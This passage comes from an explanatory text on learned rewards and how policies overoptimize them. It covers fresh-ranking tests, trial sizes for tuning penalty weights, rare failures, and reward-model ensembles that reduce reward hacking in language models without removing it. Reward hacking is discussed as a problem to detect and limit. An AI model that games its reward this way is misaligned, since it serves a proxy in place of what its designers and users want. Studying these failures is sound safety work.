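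Even fresh rankings may not be enough to repair the reward. In a preliminary test, Tien and colleagues ranked ten runs by the latest policy against each other and against the old data, updated the reward and the policy, and repeated this 50 times. The reward still ordered pairs of runs accurately, but the policy performed badly. Fresh rankings can reveal that a policy has gone too far without showing the learner what to do instead.

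The most direct test is to try several penalty weights and measure the true return of each policy. Cai and colleagues did something close to this when they kept the version of each model that performed best on validation questions. The test can take many trials, however. For the noisy commuter, about 40 mornings with each policy are enough for the gain from a power of 2 to reach twice its standard error. For the habitual commuter, the gain from a power of 1.5 is only 0.11, and reaching the same standard takes about 4,600 mornings with each policy.

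So a short trial can detect a large improvement or a serious failure, but it cannot fine-tune the penalty. It may also miss rare disasters. If an accident has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in each run, a trial of 100 runs will miss it about 90 percent of the time. A learner that picks the option with the best of many noisy results will also overestimate how good that option is.

The learner can fit several rewards to the same data and stop moving away from the demonstrated behaviour where their predictions diverge. This needs no new information about the true reward. It would help with the delivery robot, because the best speed varies widely among the curved rewards that fit its ranking. But if the designer allows only rewards proportional to speed, every fitted reward is highest at the maximum speed.

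Disagreement between fits therefore reveals gaps in the data, but not errors that all the fits share. A 2024 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues, cited in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), similarly found that for language models, ensembles, which combine several reward models, "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Any number of Boltzmann fits to a long record of the habitual commuter's choices would all rank B as the best route.
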